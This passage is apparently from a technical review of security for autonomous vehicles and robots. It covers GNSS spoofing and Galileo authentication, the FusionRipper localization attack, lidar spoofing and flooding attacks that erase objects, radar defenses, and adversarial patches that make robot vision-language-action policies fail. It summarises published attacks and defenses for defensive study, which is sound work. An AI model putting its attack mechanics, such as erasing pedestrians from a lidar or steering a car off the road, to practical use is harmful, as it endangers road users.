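A vehicle usually estimates its accelerometer's bias by comparing its readings with satellite positions. This works well without an attack, but forged positions that drift slowly from the true ones can corrupt the bias estimate, and the inertial prediction then follows the false position. Wheel sensors can slow the drift in the estimated position, but they still need an accurate heading, since an error of one degree at 50 km/h moves the estimate sideways by 24 centimeters every second. Authenticating satellite signals would make positions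 harder to forge.

### FusionRipper

Many self-driving systems correct inertial drift by matching lidar scans to a detailed map. Shen and colleagues studied Apollo's system, which combines satellite, inertial and lidar positioning in a Kalman filter and has a reported average error of 5.4 centimeters.

This combination usually resisted satellite spoofing. The researchers searched for the most damaging sequence of false positions in many ten-second windows of a recorded drive. In 76% of the windows, even that sequence pushed the estimated position less than 0.9 meters off course. With simulated, noise-free sensors, the largest deviation was under 8 centimeters. Five lidar positions arrived between every two satellite positions and quickly corrected the error.

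In 14% of the windows, however, the deviation exceeded two meters and grew exponentially. These windows occurred when the filter and the lidar positioning were both relatively uncertain. A simple example shows why uncertainty helps the attacker. Suppose the satellite receiver has a standard error of 0.2 meters:

| Standard error of the filter's prediction | Largest false residual that passes the chi-square test | Weight K | Resulting shift in the estimate |
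|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 meters | 0.44 meters | 0.2 | 0.09 meters |
| 0.4 meters | 0.88 meters | 0.8 | 0.70 meters |

When the filter is uncertain, it accepts a larger error and gives it more weight. Once the estimate has moved far enough, the filter rejects the genuine lidar positions that could have corrected the error, because they fail its chi-square outlier test. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

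Their attack, FusionRipper, waits for such a period and then rapidly increases the false offset. The car steers to correct a deviation that doesn't exist, which moves it off its real course in the opposite direction. On six recorded drives, attacks lasting up to two minutes pushed the estimate far enough to take the car off the road at least 97% of the time, and into the opposite lane at least 91.3% of the time. The attacks took less than 35 seconds on average.

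Those rates apply to the best attack settings for each drive. When the researchers chose the settings in advance, the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. The attacker also has to follow the car and track its position accurately. The main results come from replaying recorded sensor data, so they show that the positioning software is vulnerable but don't measure how often the attack would work on a public road.

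### When the trusted reference is attacked

All of these checks need a reference that the attacker can't change. If an attacker falsifies only a robot's joint angles, VPC predicts the arm in the wrong part of the image and may raise an alarm even though the image is genuine. If attackers control both the joint readings and the image, they can make both show the same false position. Tampering with joint sensors normally requires access to the robot's hardware or network, which someone who only puts up a poster doesn't have.

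The motion sensors in vehicles are more exposed. Choi and colleagues cite earlier attacks that used sound to disturb gyroscopes and accelerometers, and magnetic fields to falsify wheel speeds. A false acceleration can shift a Kalman filter's prediction so far that the filter rejects genuine satellite positions. The residual doesn't show which source is false, as is also the case when a camera and a lidar disagree.

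An attacker who controls the network between a robot and its controller can remove the disagreement between predicted and measured motion. *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation* (2024) describes attacks that do this by altering both the commands and the sensor data. Suppose the controller orders a left turn. The attacker changes the command to a right turn, then mirrors the reported positions so that they show a left turn. The readings match the prediction, so the residual stays at its normal level and no threshold can expose the attack. Encrypting the connection can make such attacks harder.

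The machine can also move in ways that make it harder to deceive. Choi and colleagues propose that a vehicle occasionally switch to secret control settings and make a few test maneuvers, which an attacker would struggle to imitate. They did not test the idea, and the maneuvers would interrupt the vehicle's work. *Secure Trajectory Planning Against Undetectable Spoofing Attacks* (2019) proves that some routes rule out undetectable attacks for a robot with satellite positioning and a radio signal strength sensor. If the robot steers like a simple wheeled vehicle, one condition for most starting directions is that it drive straight at top speed for the whole route, which few real tasks allow.

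## Can a lidar or radar tell its own echoes from forged ones?

A lidar or radar can reject many forged echoes if it varies its own signals unpredictably and accepts only echoes that match. This makes it hard to forge a convincing car on most newer lidars, but it doesn't reliably stop an attacker from erasing real objects. In 2025, researchers attacked three commercial lidars that check their pulses for a code and erased at least 96% of the points in the area they attacked.

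### Why a plain pulse is easy to forge

A lidar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, which is about 67 nanoseconds for an object 10 meters away. A simple receiver records when light arrives but not which device sent it. If an attacker's pulse arrives 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires and is stronger than the real echo, the lidar records a point at 10 meters.

An attacker who merely sends each pulse back can only create points farther away than the attacker, because any delay adds distance. To create closer points, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire next. The Velodyne VLP-16, the lidar in most early studies, fires on a fixed schedule, so its next pulse is easy to predict.

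*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) showed how forged points could affect a car's decisions. The researchers could reliably forge about 60 points, while a real car can return a thousand. Apollo's detector didn't register simple shapes or random patterns as obstacles, so they used full access to it to compute patterns that it did. These worked about 75% of the time. In a simulation, a fake obstacle made the car plan to stop from 43 km/h within one second. The simulator ignored physics, and few real cars could brake that hard, but even a gentler emergency stop could cause a rear-end collision.

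With better equipment, attackers later no longer needed to exploit the detector. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, forged over 6,000 points on a VLP-16, enough to draw a complete car at close range. But it was the only one of the seven lidars in this test on which they could choose the shape the forged points formed.

### Random firing times

Many newer lidars vary the time between pulses, so an attacker has to guess when the next pulse will fire. Each wrong guess puts a forged point at the wrong distance, which scatters the points meant to form a fake car.

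Manufacturers added this feature mainly to stop lidars from interfering with each other. Pham and Xiong (2020), in *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques*, reviewed 184 papers and found no strong connection between academic security research and what the industry had implemented.

Sato and colleagues measured the firing times of five lidars and simulated forged cars with matching errors. The table shows how often one detector, PointPillars, reported the forged cars after training on different data.

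| Training data | Fixed firing times | Random firing times, average |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

Random timing protected three versions of the detector well but barely protected the other two, the Lyft and nuScenes versions. These two can detect a car from as few as 10 points, so a few forged points in the right place are enough to create a fake one. The same sensitivity made it harder for an attacker to erase a real car.

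The exact percentages are uncertain because the simulated errors seem to be twice as large as they should be. For the Helios lidar, the measured variation was about 5 nanoseconds. That moves a point by 0.75 meters, because the light travels there and back, but the simulation used 1.5 meters. The simulated errors for the other four lidars are also about double.

### Flooding the receiver to erase objects

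Scattered false points can still do harm. On one lidar with random timing, the attack created over 19,000 of them, and the shape of the room disappeared from the point cloud.

Sato and colleagues developed this into an attack that erases objects. The attacker sends pulses more often than the lidar does, so a false pulse arrives during every measurement and the attacker doesn't need to know when the lidar fires. The false pulses move the real points to random distances. In a test with real vehicles, Apollo's detector missed all five cars in front of the lidar for more than ten seconds.

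They also simulated a car driving toward a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h. The attack began when the car came within a set distance of the vehicle.

| Lidar | Relevant feature | Crashes, attack from 15 meters | Crashes, attack from 18 meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Helios | Random firing times | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
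| XT32 | Coded pulse pairs | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Sato and colleagues rate random timing as highly effective against both forged and erased objects, but the crash results don't support this rating for erased objects. With the Helios, the detector occasionally found the vehicle ahead, but too briefly to prevent a crash.

### Coded pulses and the chance of a correct guess

Pulse fingerprinting adds a code to each measurement. The XT32 lidar fires pairs of pulses and appears to change the interval between them from one measurement to the next. The receiver accepts an incoming pair only if it has the expected interval.

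If the lidar chooses among N distinguishable codes at random, one guess has a 1/N chance of being right. The chance of at least one match in m independent guesses is

1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵐ

The XT32's intervals range from about 250 to 450 nanoseconds. If the receiver could distinguish intervals 10 nanoseconds apart, it would have about 20 codes. One guess would match 5% of the time, and 45 guesses would produce at least one match 90% of the time.

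Flooding the receiver gives the attacker many guesses at once. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, estimate the chance of a match as

min(1, tolerance / time between attack pulses)

With a tolerance of 10 nanoseconds, forged pulses 100 nanoseconds apart would match 10% of the time, and forged pulses 10 nanoseconds apart would always match. Adding more intervals wouldn't help, because such a dense series of pulses contains a pair with almost any interval. A smaller tolerance would help, but the lidar might then reject genuine echoes that arrive slightly distorted.

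The original flooding attack pulsed too slowly to match the XT32's code often, so it removed only 113 points, about 2% of the total. Faster pulses overheat the attacker's laser and weaken it. The 2025 attack avoids this by sending fast pulses only while the lidar is scanning the object to be erased. On all three lidars with coded pulses, including the XT32, it removed at least 96% of the points in an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. The XT32's perfect record in the earlier crash simulation is therefore no longer evidence that it is safe.

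The researchers also attacked a lidar on a moving car from the roadside, aiming automatically from up to 110 meters away. At 60 km/h, the attack on coded lidars worked every time until the car was 40 meters away. The car's braking distance was 20 meters, so it might still have had time to stop if the object reappeared at 40 meters. Against lidars without codes, the older attack worked at least 96% of the time down to 20 meters. In a separate test, a car running the Autoware driving software crashed into a mock vehicle. All the road tests assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height.

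The code also gave little protection against forged cars. A detector that recognizes partly hidden cars may report a car if an attacker can place about 100 points correctly. In simulation, limiting the attacker to 100 points reduced the success of forged cars by only 3% on average.

### A code in both timing and strength

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, describe a lidar chip that adds a second part to the code. For each measurement, the design randomizes both the interval between two pulses and the ratio of their strengths. The receiver accepts a pair only if

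|measured interval − expected interval| ≤ τ

|measured ratio − expected ratio| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are the tolerances. A distant object weakens both pulses by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the lidar had 20 intervals and 5 ratios, it would have 100 codes, and a single random guess would match 1% of the time. If a flood of pulses always matched the interval, only the ratio would provide protection, and a random ratio would match 20% of the time.

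In a test with a pedestrian 40 meters away, every measurement made without the code failed under attack, and the pedestrian disappeared from the point cloud. With the code, 73% of measurements succeeded under attack, and the pedestrian reappeared. When there was no attack, all measurements succeeded with or without the code.

In this test, the researchers scanned the scene twice under attack, with the laser at a different strength each time, and applied the strength check to the recorded data afterward. The chip did not check the codes during the test, so the result supports the idea but doesn't show that the chip can send and check a new code for every measurement. The test also used the original flooding attack, which coded lidars had already resisted fairly well. Nobody has tested this design against the faster 2025 attack.

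The lidar lost the other 27% of measurements, so it had no correct distance for those directions. If the losses were spread evenly, a pedestrian who normally returns 100 points would still return 73, which is probably enough for detection. But the detector could miss the pedestrian if many losses fell in one place, or if the pedestrian was far away and returned only a few points.

### Checking for echoes when nothing was sent

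A sensor can also skip a pulse at random and check whether an echo arrives anyway. PyCRA, a scheme by Shoukry and colleagues, uses this kind of challenge to protect magnetic sensors and radio tag readers. Cao and colleagues suggested it for lidar in 2019 but did not test it.

Suppose a lidar skips 1% of its pulses at random. An attacker who transmits continuously has a 37% chance of avoiding all the gaps over 100 pulses and a 1% chance over 459. The VLP-16 fires 459 pulses in less than two milliseconds, so it would detect a continuous attack almost immediately while facing the attacker.

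To avoid detection, the attacker must notice each missing pulse and stop transmitting in time. A device that sends back the pulses it receives does this automatically, because it has nothing to send back when the lidar is silent. Another car's lidar could cause a false alarm by sending light during a gap. Even a correct alarm doesn't restore points that the attack erased.

### Randomized radar signals

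Many car radars transmit a chirp, a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen further, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance:

f = 2Bd / (cT)

where d is the distance, c is the speed of light, B is the range of frequencies in the chirp and T is its duration. The test radar used by Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Who is in Control?*, swept through 300 MHz in 30 microseconds, so an object 30 meters away produced a difference of 2 MHz. An attacker who copies the chirp and sends it at the right time can create the same difference.

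Sun and colleagues propose randomly changing the starting frequency or phase (position in the wave's cycle) of each chirp. If the attacker's starting frequency is wrong by 5 MHz, the forged object appears 75 meters away from its intended position. If the phase is wrong, the forged signals don't reinforce each other across chirps. In their test, the forged object became a smear with no clear peak.

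To match a randomized chirp, the attacker would have to measure its starting values and respond within the same 30 microseconds. Sun and colleagues tested only an attacker who kept using a fixed phase. A device that relays the radar's own signal would copy the random values without measuring them.

The study's 98.9% detection rate is for a different defense, which looks for changes in how the received signal's strength and phase are distributed, measuring the spread and shape of each distribution. The researchers trained a model on 3,000 signals without an attack and tested it on 3,000 signals with one. The reported test set contained no clean signals, so it provides no false alarm rate. A detector that raised an alarm for every signal would score 100% on this test. At the radar's rate of about 237 frames a second, even a 1% false alarm rate per frame would produce more than two false alarms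 a second.

### Do forged objects block light?

Software can also check the point cloud for physically impossible objects. CARLO, a defense from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), checks whether a detected car blocks laser pulses as a solid car would. For example, if a real car nearby would block 2,000 pulses but an attacker forges only 200 points, the other 1,800 pulses reach the road or buildings behind the fake car, and CARLO can reject it.

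CARLO was designed on the assumption that an attacker could forge at most 200 points. An attacker who can forge 6,000 can replace the echo of every pulse that would hit the fake car if it were real, so no pulse seems to pass through it. The frustum attack by Hallyburton and colleagues needs far fewer points and also got past CARLO.

Shadow-Catcher checks the area behind an object. A lidar at height H can't measure the ground directly behind an object of height h at distance d, and the length of this shadow is

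d · h / (H − h)

A car 1.5 meters tall and 8 meters away should leave a 24-meter shadow behind it in the scan of a lidar 2 meters above the road. If many ground points appear in that shadow, the car may be forged. But an attacker who forges a full set of points can replace these ground points too.

These checks might work better on newer lidars, where attackers can't choose the shape of a forged object. But they only examine objects that the detector has reported, so they can't find an erased pedestrian. Sato and colleagues suggest looking for the random noise that flooding leaves in the point cloud. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) compares lidar data with the vehicle's own motion to detect forged points that corrupt its estimated position.

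### Attacks that authentication can't stop

Authentication can reject a false pulse but can't recover a real echo that a stronger signal has drowned out. If a jammer covers every echo from a pedestrian, the lidar may detect a problem and still have no measurement of the pedestrian. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that a jammed point cloud is close to random noise and contains too little information to recover the scene. It therefore tries to rebuild the points from the full waveform, the record of the light's strength over time.

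A real object also returns authentic echoes, even if it is designed to deceive. The altered traffic cone that fooled both camera and lidar detectors would pass every pulse check, because the lidar measured its surface correctly and the error came from the detector.

### Costs in range, speed and hardware

A lidar can fire at random times with little loss of performance. One lidar in the study by Sato and colleagues varied the interval between firings from about 4.0 to 4.3 microseconds. If it could otherwise fire every 4.0 microseconds, it would lose less than 4% of its measurements. Random timing needs no extra laser power and doesn't shorten the lidar's range.

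Longer pulse codes shorten a lidar's range because eye-safety rules limit the laser's total power. If a lidar splits the same power among N pulses, its range falls to roughly 1/√N of the original. A lidar with a range of 200 meters would reach 141 meters with two pulses and 100 meters with four. A laser wavelength that is safer for the eye, such as 1,550 nanometers, would allow stronger pulses.

Codes can also lower the frame rate. Light takes 0.8 microseconds to travel 120 meters and back. If a lidar with that range waits for each echo before firing again, a 0.45-microsecond gap between paired pulses reduces measurements per second by 36%.

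The prototype by Nonaka and colleagues reached 120 meters with a target that reflected 90% of the light, but only 50 meters with one that reflected 10%, as dark clothing might. They attribute this limit to the prototype's optics. The chip's receiver circuits use 3.1 milliwatts per channel, or about 50 milliwatts for all 16 channels. That is 60% less than an earlier design, because the chip converts signals to digital form only when a pulse arrives. These power figures don't include the laser or the scanning mirror, or show how much power the security feature adds.

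Lidars that use continuous light with a changing frequency are less sensitive to outside light, but Nonaka and colleagues consider them too expensive for most cars. Sato and colleagues' 2023 study didn't test this type of lidar or the proprietary designs in Waymo's robotaxis, so its results may not apply to either.

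## Can a receiver tell genuine satellite navigation signals from forged ones?

A receiver can verify that a message from Galileo, Europe's counterpart to GPS, is genuine. But as of late 2026, no operational public service lets receivers verify a signal's arrival time, which they use to calculate their position. An attacker who replays genuine signals with a slight delay can give a car or drone a false position while every message passes the check. Engineers are testing services that would also authenticate the code used to measure arrival time. Receivers can also look for signs of forgery in the signal's strength, shape and direction.

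### How a receiver computes its position

Each satellite broadcasts a repeating code and a message that describes its orbit and clock. The receiver shifts its own copy of the code until it lines up with the incoming one, which shows when the signal arrived. Multiplying the apparent travel time by the speed of light gives a range:

ρ = d + c·b

Here d is the true distance to the satellite, c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. An error of one millisecond changes every range by 300 kilometers, so the receiver has to calculate b along with its three coordinates. Solving for these four unknowns requires at least four satellites.

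Governments publish the codes and message formats of civilian signals so that any company can build a receiver, but attackers can use the same information to forge signals. The real signals are also very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out. According to the European Commission's *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (2025), Poland reported 2,732 cases of jamming and spoofing in January 2025, up from around 1,900 in October 2023.

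### A tag first, its key later

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) adds proof of origin to the message. It has little room for this, since Fernandez Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, gives its capacity as 40 bits every two seconds. A standard 512-bit digital signature would take at least 26 seconds to send. OSNMA mostly uses short codes called tags instead, in this order:

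1. The satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock data, for example between 12:00:00 and 12:00:30.
2. In the next 30 seconds, it broadcasts a 40-bit tag computed from the data and a secret key.
3. In the 30 seconds after that, it broadcasts the key.
4. The receiver recomputes the tag from the data and the key. If the result matches the tag it received earlier, the data is genuine.

While the satellite is sending the tag, only Galileo's operators know the key. Anyone else would have to guess the tag and would have about a one in 1.1 trillion chance of guessing correctly.

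The receiver must also confirm that the key came from Galileo. The operators create a long chain of keys in which each key is computed from the next one:

Kᵢ = Hash(Kᵢ₊₁)

A hash function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The operators start with the last key, hash it repeatedly to produce the earlier ones, and publish the keys in the opposite order. A receiver can check a new key by hashing it and comparing the result with the previous key, but nobody can use a published key to find the next. After ten minutes without a signal, the receiver hashes the new key 20 times to connect it to the last one it verified. A full digital signature protects the first key in the chain.

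Only some Galileo satellites send OSNMA data at any one time, but their tags can also authenticate the other satellites' messages. The satellites all use the same key chain, so a receiver can assemble one key from several satellites' signals.

### Why the receiver needs a trustworthy clock

Once a key is public, anyone can use it to compute a valid tag for false data. The receiver therefore must know that each tag arrived before its key became public. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) set a 30-second limit, so the receiver's clock uncertainty must be below 15 seconds in either direction. A receiver with a larger uncertainty, but still below 165 seconds, can use special tags whose keys arrive five minutes later. At 165 seconds or more, it must not use OSNMA.

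This can be a problem for a parked car. A quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day, so it reaches the 15-second limit after about nine days. The guidelines suggest getting the time from an external clock or a secure network connection. They also warn that the time computed from authenticated messages is not itself authenticated, so using it to correct the clock is risky.

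Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, exploited insecure clock sources to make two commercial and two software-based receivers accept false positions despite OSNMA. The attacks did not break the cryptography, so a manufacturer can address this weakness by protecting the clock and every connection that can set it.

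### What OSNMA requires and what it is for

OSNMA has been operational since July 24, 2025. A receiver needs software for the cryptographic calculations, protected storage for the keys, and an initial download from the European GNSS Service Centre, which supports Galileo's users. The service is free, and many existing receivers need only a software update to use it. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must have an OSNMA-capable smart tachograph, which records driving times.

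A self-driving car needs more assurance than a tachograph does that its navigation signals are genuine. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts OSNMA to uses that don't affect human safety, unless certified or legally approved systems complement it. The EU has no plans at this stage to certify receivers, so buyers have to trust that the manufacturer implemented the checks correctly.

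### Replayed signals still pass

If an attacker records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it one microsecond later, the measured range grows by 300 meters, the distance light travels in that time. The message is unchanged, so its tag still verifies. OSNMA's clock check can't detect the delay because it tolerates errors of up to 15 seconds.

If an attacker rebroadcasts recorded satellite signals with the same extra delay on each, the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock and computes the recording antenna's position instead of its own. Delaying the satellites' signals by different amounts can shift the computed position further. The European Space Agency's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* notes that this kind of attack is harder to detect than other spoofing because the signals are authentic.

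The EU's guidelines state that a position computed with OSNMA "cannot be considered authenticated", because OSNMA doesn't verify the ranges. It mainly stops attackers who invent or alter the message. It doesn't prevent jamming, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

### Authenticating the code that measures distance

A satellite can make its ranging code harder to forge by including secret parts that nobody else can generate in advance. The receiver records the signal, obtains the secret parts later, and checks whether they were in the recording at the right time.

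Galileo's Signal Authentication Service (SAS) lets a receiver check for forged signals using an encrypted signal called E6-C. A server publishes short pieces of that signal's code in advance, encrypted with OSNMA keys that are still secret. Once a satellite broadcasts the right key, the receiver decrypts the piece and looks for it in the signal it recorded earlier. The receiver doesn't have to store a permanent secret that a thief could extract.

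SAS checks only brief pieces of the signal. One setting in *Beyond OSNMA*, a presentation by the EU's space agency (EUSPA), uses pieces 8 milliseconds long. With one piece every 30 seconds, the receiver would check less than 0.03% of the signal and would have to rely on other checks in between.

The American counterpart is Chimera, a protocol that authenticates a GPS satellite's orbit data and ranging signal together. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Navigation Technology Satellite* describes plans to test it on an experimental satellite called NTS-3. *NTS-3*, from the satellite's manufacturer, L3Harris, dates the launch announcement to August 13, 2025. MeriTalk's *Space Force Launches Experimental Navigation Satellite* reports that the launch had been delayed from 2022 and that operators planned about 100 experiments over the following year.

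| Service | Verifies ranges? | Progress by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo OSNMA | No | Operational since July 2025 |
| Galileo SAS | Yes | Two satellites permanently encrypted since December 2025; service planned for early 2027 |
| Authentication on second-generation Galileo satellites | Yes | Planned |
| GPS Chimera | Yes | Experimental; apparently no published results from orbit |

EUSPA planned to encrypt E6-C on the rest of the Galileo satellites in the second half of 2026. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) excludes three of the oldest satellites from this plan. It is unclear whether the work is on schedule. *Testing Galileo SAS with Encrypted Signal in Space* presents the first results with the encrypted signal from orbit.

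Code authentication doesn't completely stop replay, because a rebroadcast signal also contains the secret parts of the code. But the attacker can't send those parts before the satellite does, so a replay can only add delay. A receiver with its own accurate clock can check for that delay.

### Signs of forgery in the signal

A receiver with a stable clock can predict how its clock error b will change. If the prediction drifts by at most 10 nanoseconds per second, a sudden delay of one microsecond is 100 times the drift allowed in one second and should raise an alarm. But an attacker who adds 10 nanoseconds every second stays within the tolerance and reaches one microsecond after 100 seconds. Inertial sensors have the same difficulty detecting slow changes in position. The clock check is also weaker after 100 seconds in a tunnel, because the prediction may be wrong by a microsecond even without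 an attack.

Signal power can also help reveal forged signals. Jamming and spoofing both raise the total power reaching the receiver, but jamming makes the satellite signals harder to pick out, while spoofed signals may still look clear. The EU's guidelines therefore recommend comparing the receiver's automatic gain, which falls as incoming power rises, with its measure of signal quality.

An attacker can avoid a large rise in power by keeping the forged signal about as strong as the real one. But the two signals then overlap and distort the correlation peak, the curve that shows how well the receiver's copy of the code matches the incoming signal at each time shift. For a simple code, the match falls in a straight line from 1 at the correct shift to 0 when the copy is off by one code element. Each element lasts about one microsecond in the basic civilian codes of GPS and Galileo.

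With one signal, the match half an element from the peak is 0.5, or 50% of its maximum. Suppose an equally strong forged signal arrives a quarter of an element later and lines up in phase. Halfway between the two signals, the combined match is 0.875 + 0.875 = 1.75. Half an element to either side of that point, it is 0.625 + 0.375 = 1, or 57% of the maximum, so the peak is flatter than with one signal.

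This check works only while the signals overlap. If the forged signal is more than two elements away, or strong enough to mask the genuine one, its peak looks normal. Reflections from buildings can also flatten the peak, so a sensitive threshold would cause false alarms in a city.

These checks don't need expensive equipment. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) uses an ordinary commercial receiver and antenna. The paper sets the alarm thresholds with data from California, then tests the method on jamming and replayed signals in Norway, so the thresholds were not tuned to the test attacks.

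### Antennas that measure direction

Genuine signals come from satellites all over the sky, but a single spoofer sends all its signals from one place. A receiver with two antennas can detect this from the phase difference between them:

phase difference = 360° · (a / λ) · sin θ

where a is the distance between the antennas, λ is the signal's wavelength and θ is the signal's angle from vertical, measured toward one of the antennas. The main GPS and Galileo signals have a wavelength of 19 centimeters. With antennas 9.5 centimeters apart, a satellite directly overhead gives a phase difference of 0° and one at 30° from vertical gives 90°. If several satellites all give the same difference, their signals probably come from one transmitter. This check works on replayed signals too, but an attacker with transmitters in several directions would be harder to detect.

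An array of antennas can also block a spoofer. The receiver adjusts and combines the antennas' signals so that those from the spoofer's direction cancel out, a method called null steering. In principle, four antennas can cancel signals from up to three directions. A square array of four antennas with this spacing is roughly 15 to 20 centimeters wide, which fits on a car roof but may be too large or heavy for a small drone.

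### Tests with live spoofing

The best place to test these defenses outdoors is Jammertest, an annual event in Norway where the authorities permit live jamming and spoofing. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that the agency took test vehicles there and that receivers with OSNMA distinguished genuine messages from altered ones. It doesn't give the number of attacks, the error rate or the detection time, so it shows that OSNMA can work outdoors but not how reliably.

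*Jammertest 2024* (Bni Lam, Otero Villamide and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of an antenna array against a spoofer traveling in the middle of a line of vehicles. The spoofer transmitted forged GPS signals for a fixed position while the vehicles stood still for ten minutes and then drove for ten. The forged signals deceived a receiver with one antenna. An array with null steering reduced their power by 40 decibels, a factor of 10,000, which is the same as moving the transmitter 100 times as far away. The test covered one scenario with one moving spoofer, and the presentation doesn't state how accurate the resulting positions were.

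Bni Lam and colleagues also tried a lens antenna that divides the sky into 16 beams. Normally, the beam that points at a satellite receives its signal most strongly. During spoofing, several beams pointing in different directions received the signal strongly, which could reveal the attack. The system used 16 receivers, so it would be expensive to add to an ordinary car.

Manufacturers also report good results from Jammertest 2025. The receiver company u-blox combines OSNMA with checks for sudden jumps and disagreements between satellite systems. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that software from Focal Point Positioning suppressed forged signals in data recorded by a test vehicle. Both accounts rely on the companies' own claims, which are weaker evidence than an independent comparison.

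### Waiting times and lost satellites

The EU's service definition gives the times a receiver needs to compute its first position with authenticated data. Receivers should meet these times in 95% of starts under the stated conditions.

| What the receiver has at the start | Ordinary tags | Tags with slower keys |
|---|---|---|
| Public key and a verified chain key | 130 seconds | 460 seconds |
| Public key only | 300 seconds | 520 seconds |
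| Neither | Up to 6 hours | Up to 6 hours |

A receiver can avoid the six-hour wait by downloading the public key, which the satellites normally broadcast only every six hours. Even during the 130-second wait, a drone with a 20-minute battery would use 11% of its flight time if it stayed in the air, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 1.8 kilometers. After the first position, the receiver can keep using the last verified orbit data while it waits for new tags, so it doesn't have to pause before each update.

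The EU aims to provide tags for at least four satellites in at least 95% of 30-second periods over a year. It also aims to cover every Galileo satellite in view in at least 80% of ten-minute periods. These targets apply to satellites at least 5 degrees above the horizon and exclude the effects of interference and local obstacles.

Conditions in a city are much worse. In the middle of a street 20 meters wide, buildings 20 meters tall block the sky on both sides up to about 60 degrees above the horizon. In a tunnel, the receiver usually gets no satellite signals. When it comes out, it can reuse recently verified orbit data, but it has to measure new ranges.

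Using only authenticated satellites makes these gaps longer. OSNMA doesn't yet authenticate GPS messages, though the EU plans to add this, and it excludes two Galileo satellites in unusual orbits. Suppose a car in a narrow street can receive signals from four GPS satellites and three authenticated Galileo satellites. Together they are enough to compute a position, but the three Galileo satellites alone are not. If the car also uses the GPS satellites, a spoofer that forges only GPS signals can still affect the computed position, so the receiver has to check whether the two systems agree.

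## Does random variation during training protect against designed attacks?

Random variation during training helps robots cope with ordinary changes in a scene, and in one study it also protected them from a spotlight designed to make them fail. It probably protects much less against an optimized patch, because the attacker can choose thousands of pixel values and random variation almost never produces the harmful combinations. One robot policy worked about as well with a gray square or a scrambled version of the attacker's patch in view as it did with nothing added, but it failed every time with the unscrambled patch.

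### Average loss and worst-case loss

Domain randomization trains a policy with randomly varied textures, lighting, objects and sensor noise. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* that this can make the policy robust to whatever varies, and that designers usually choose the range of variation by hand. *GS-Playground* (2026), for example, shifts each simulated camera by up to 2 centimeters along each axis, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, and varies the brightness, contrast and exposure of its images. Image augmentation makes similar changes to existing pictures, such as altering colors or blanking out a random square (cutout).

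Both methods minimize the average loss over the chosen variations. Resisting an attacker requires minimizing the worst loss the attacker can cause:

| Goal | Objective |
|---|---|
| Do well on average | min over θ of E[L(θ, v)], with v drawn at random from P |
| Do well against an attacker | min over θ of max L(θ, v), with v anywhere in V |

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, v for a variation such as a texture or a patch, L for the loss, P for the distribution the designer chose, and V for everything the attacker can do.

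A model can do very well on the first objective and very badly on the second. Suppose harmful patterns fill one billionth of the space that training samples from. A million random samples then include at least one harmful pattern with a probability of

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%

Even a billion samples would miss them all 37% of the time. If one did appear among a million samples, failing on it completely would raise the average failure rate by only one in a million, so training would do little to correct that failure.

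A color patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible patches has about 18,000 digits. Attackers can follow the gradient instead of searching blindly. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) started from random pixels and reached a harmful patch this way in 8,000 steps.

Random training could still work despite this arithmetic. A network might learn a general rule from random patterns, such as ignoring squares on the table, which would also protect it from patterns that weren't in its training. Finding out whether it does requires experiments.

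In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) compared average and worst-case failure rates by putting ordinary pictures, such as barcodes, on a simulated table and changing only their position. The policy π0.5 failed 4% of tasks without a picture, 12% with pictures in random positions and 46% with pictures in positions chosen by a search. For OpenVLA, the figures were 23.5%, 33% and 71%. The harmful positions clustered in a small area. When the researchers spread the positions ten times as widely around the worst ones, π0.5's failure rate on one task suite fell from 75% to 17%.

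A position is only two numbers, so random training could probably cover the harmful places. It has no such chance with 7,500 pixel values.

### The same pixels in a different order

The cleanest evidence on patches comes from the control tests for RECLAIM, in which Zhu and colleagues ran OpenVLA without a defense under four conditions.

| In the camera's view | Success |
|---|---|
| No patch | 68.75% |
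| Gray patch | 67.9% |
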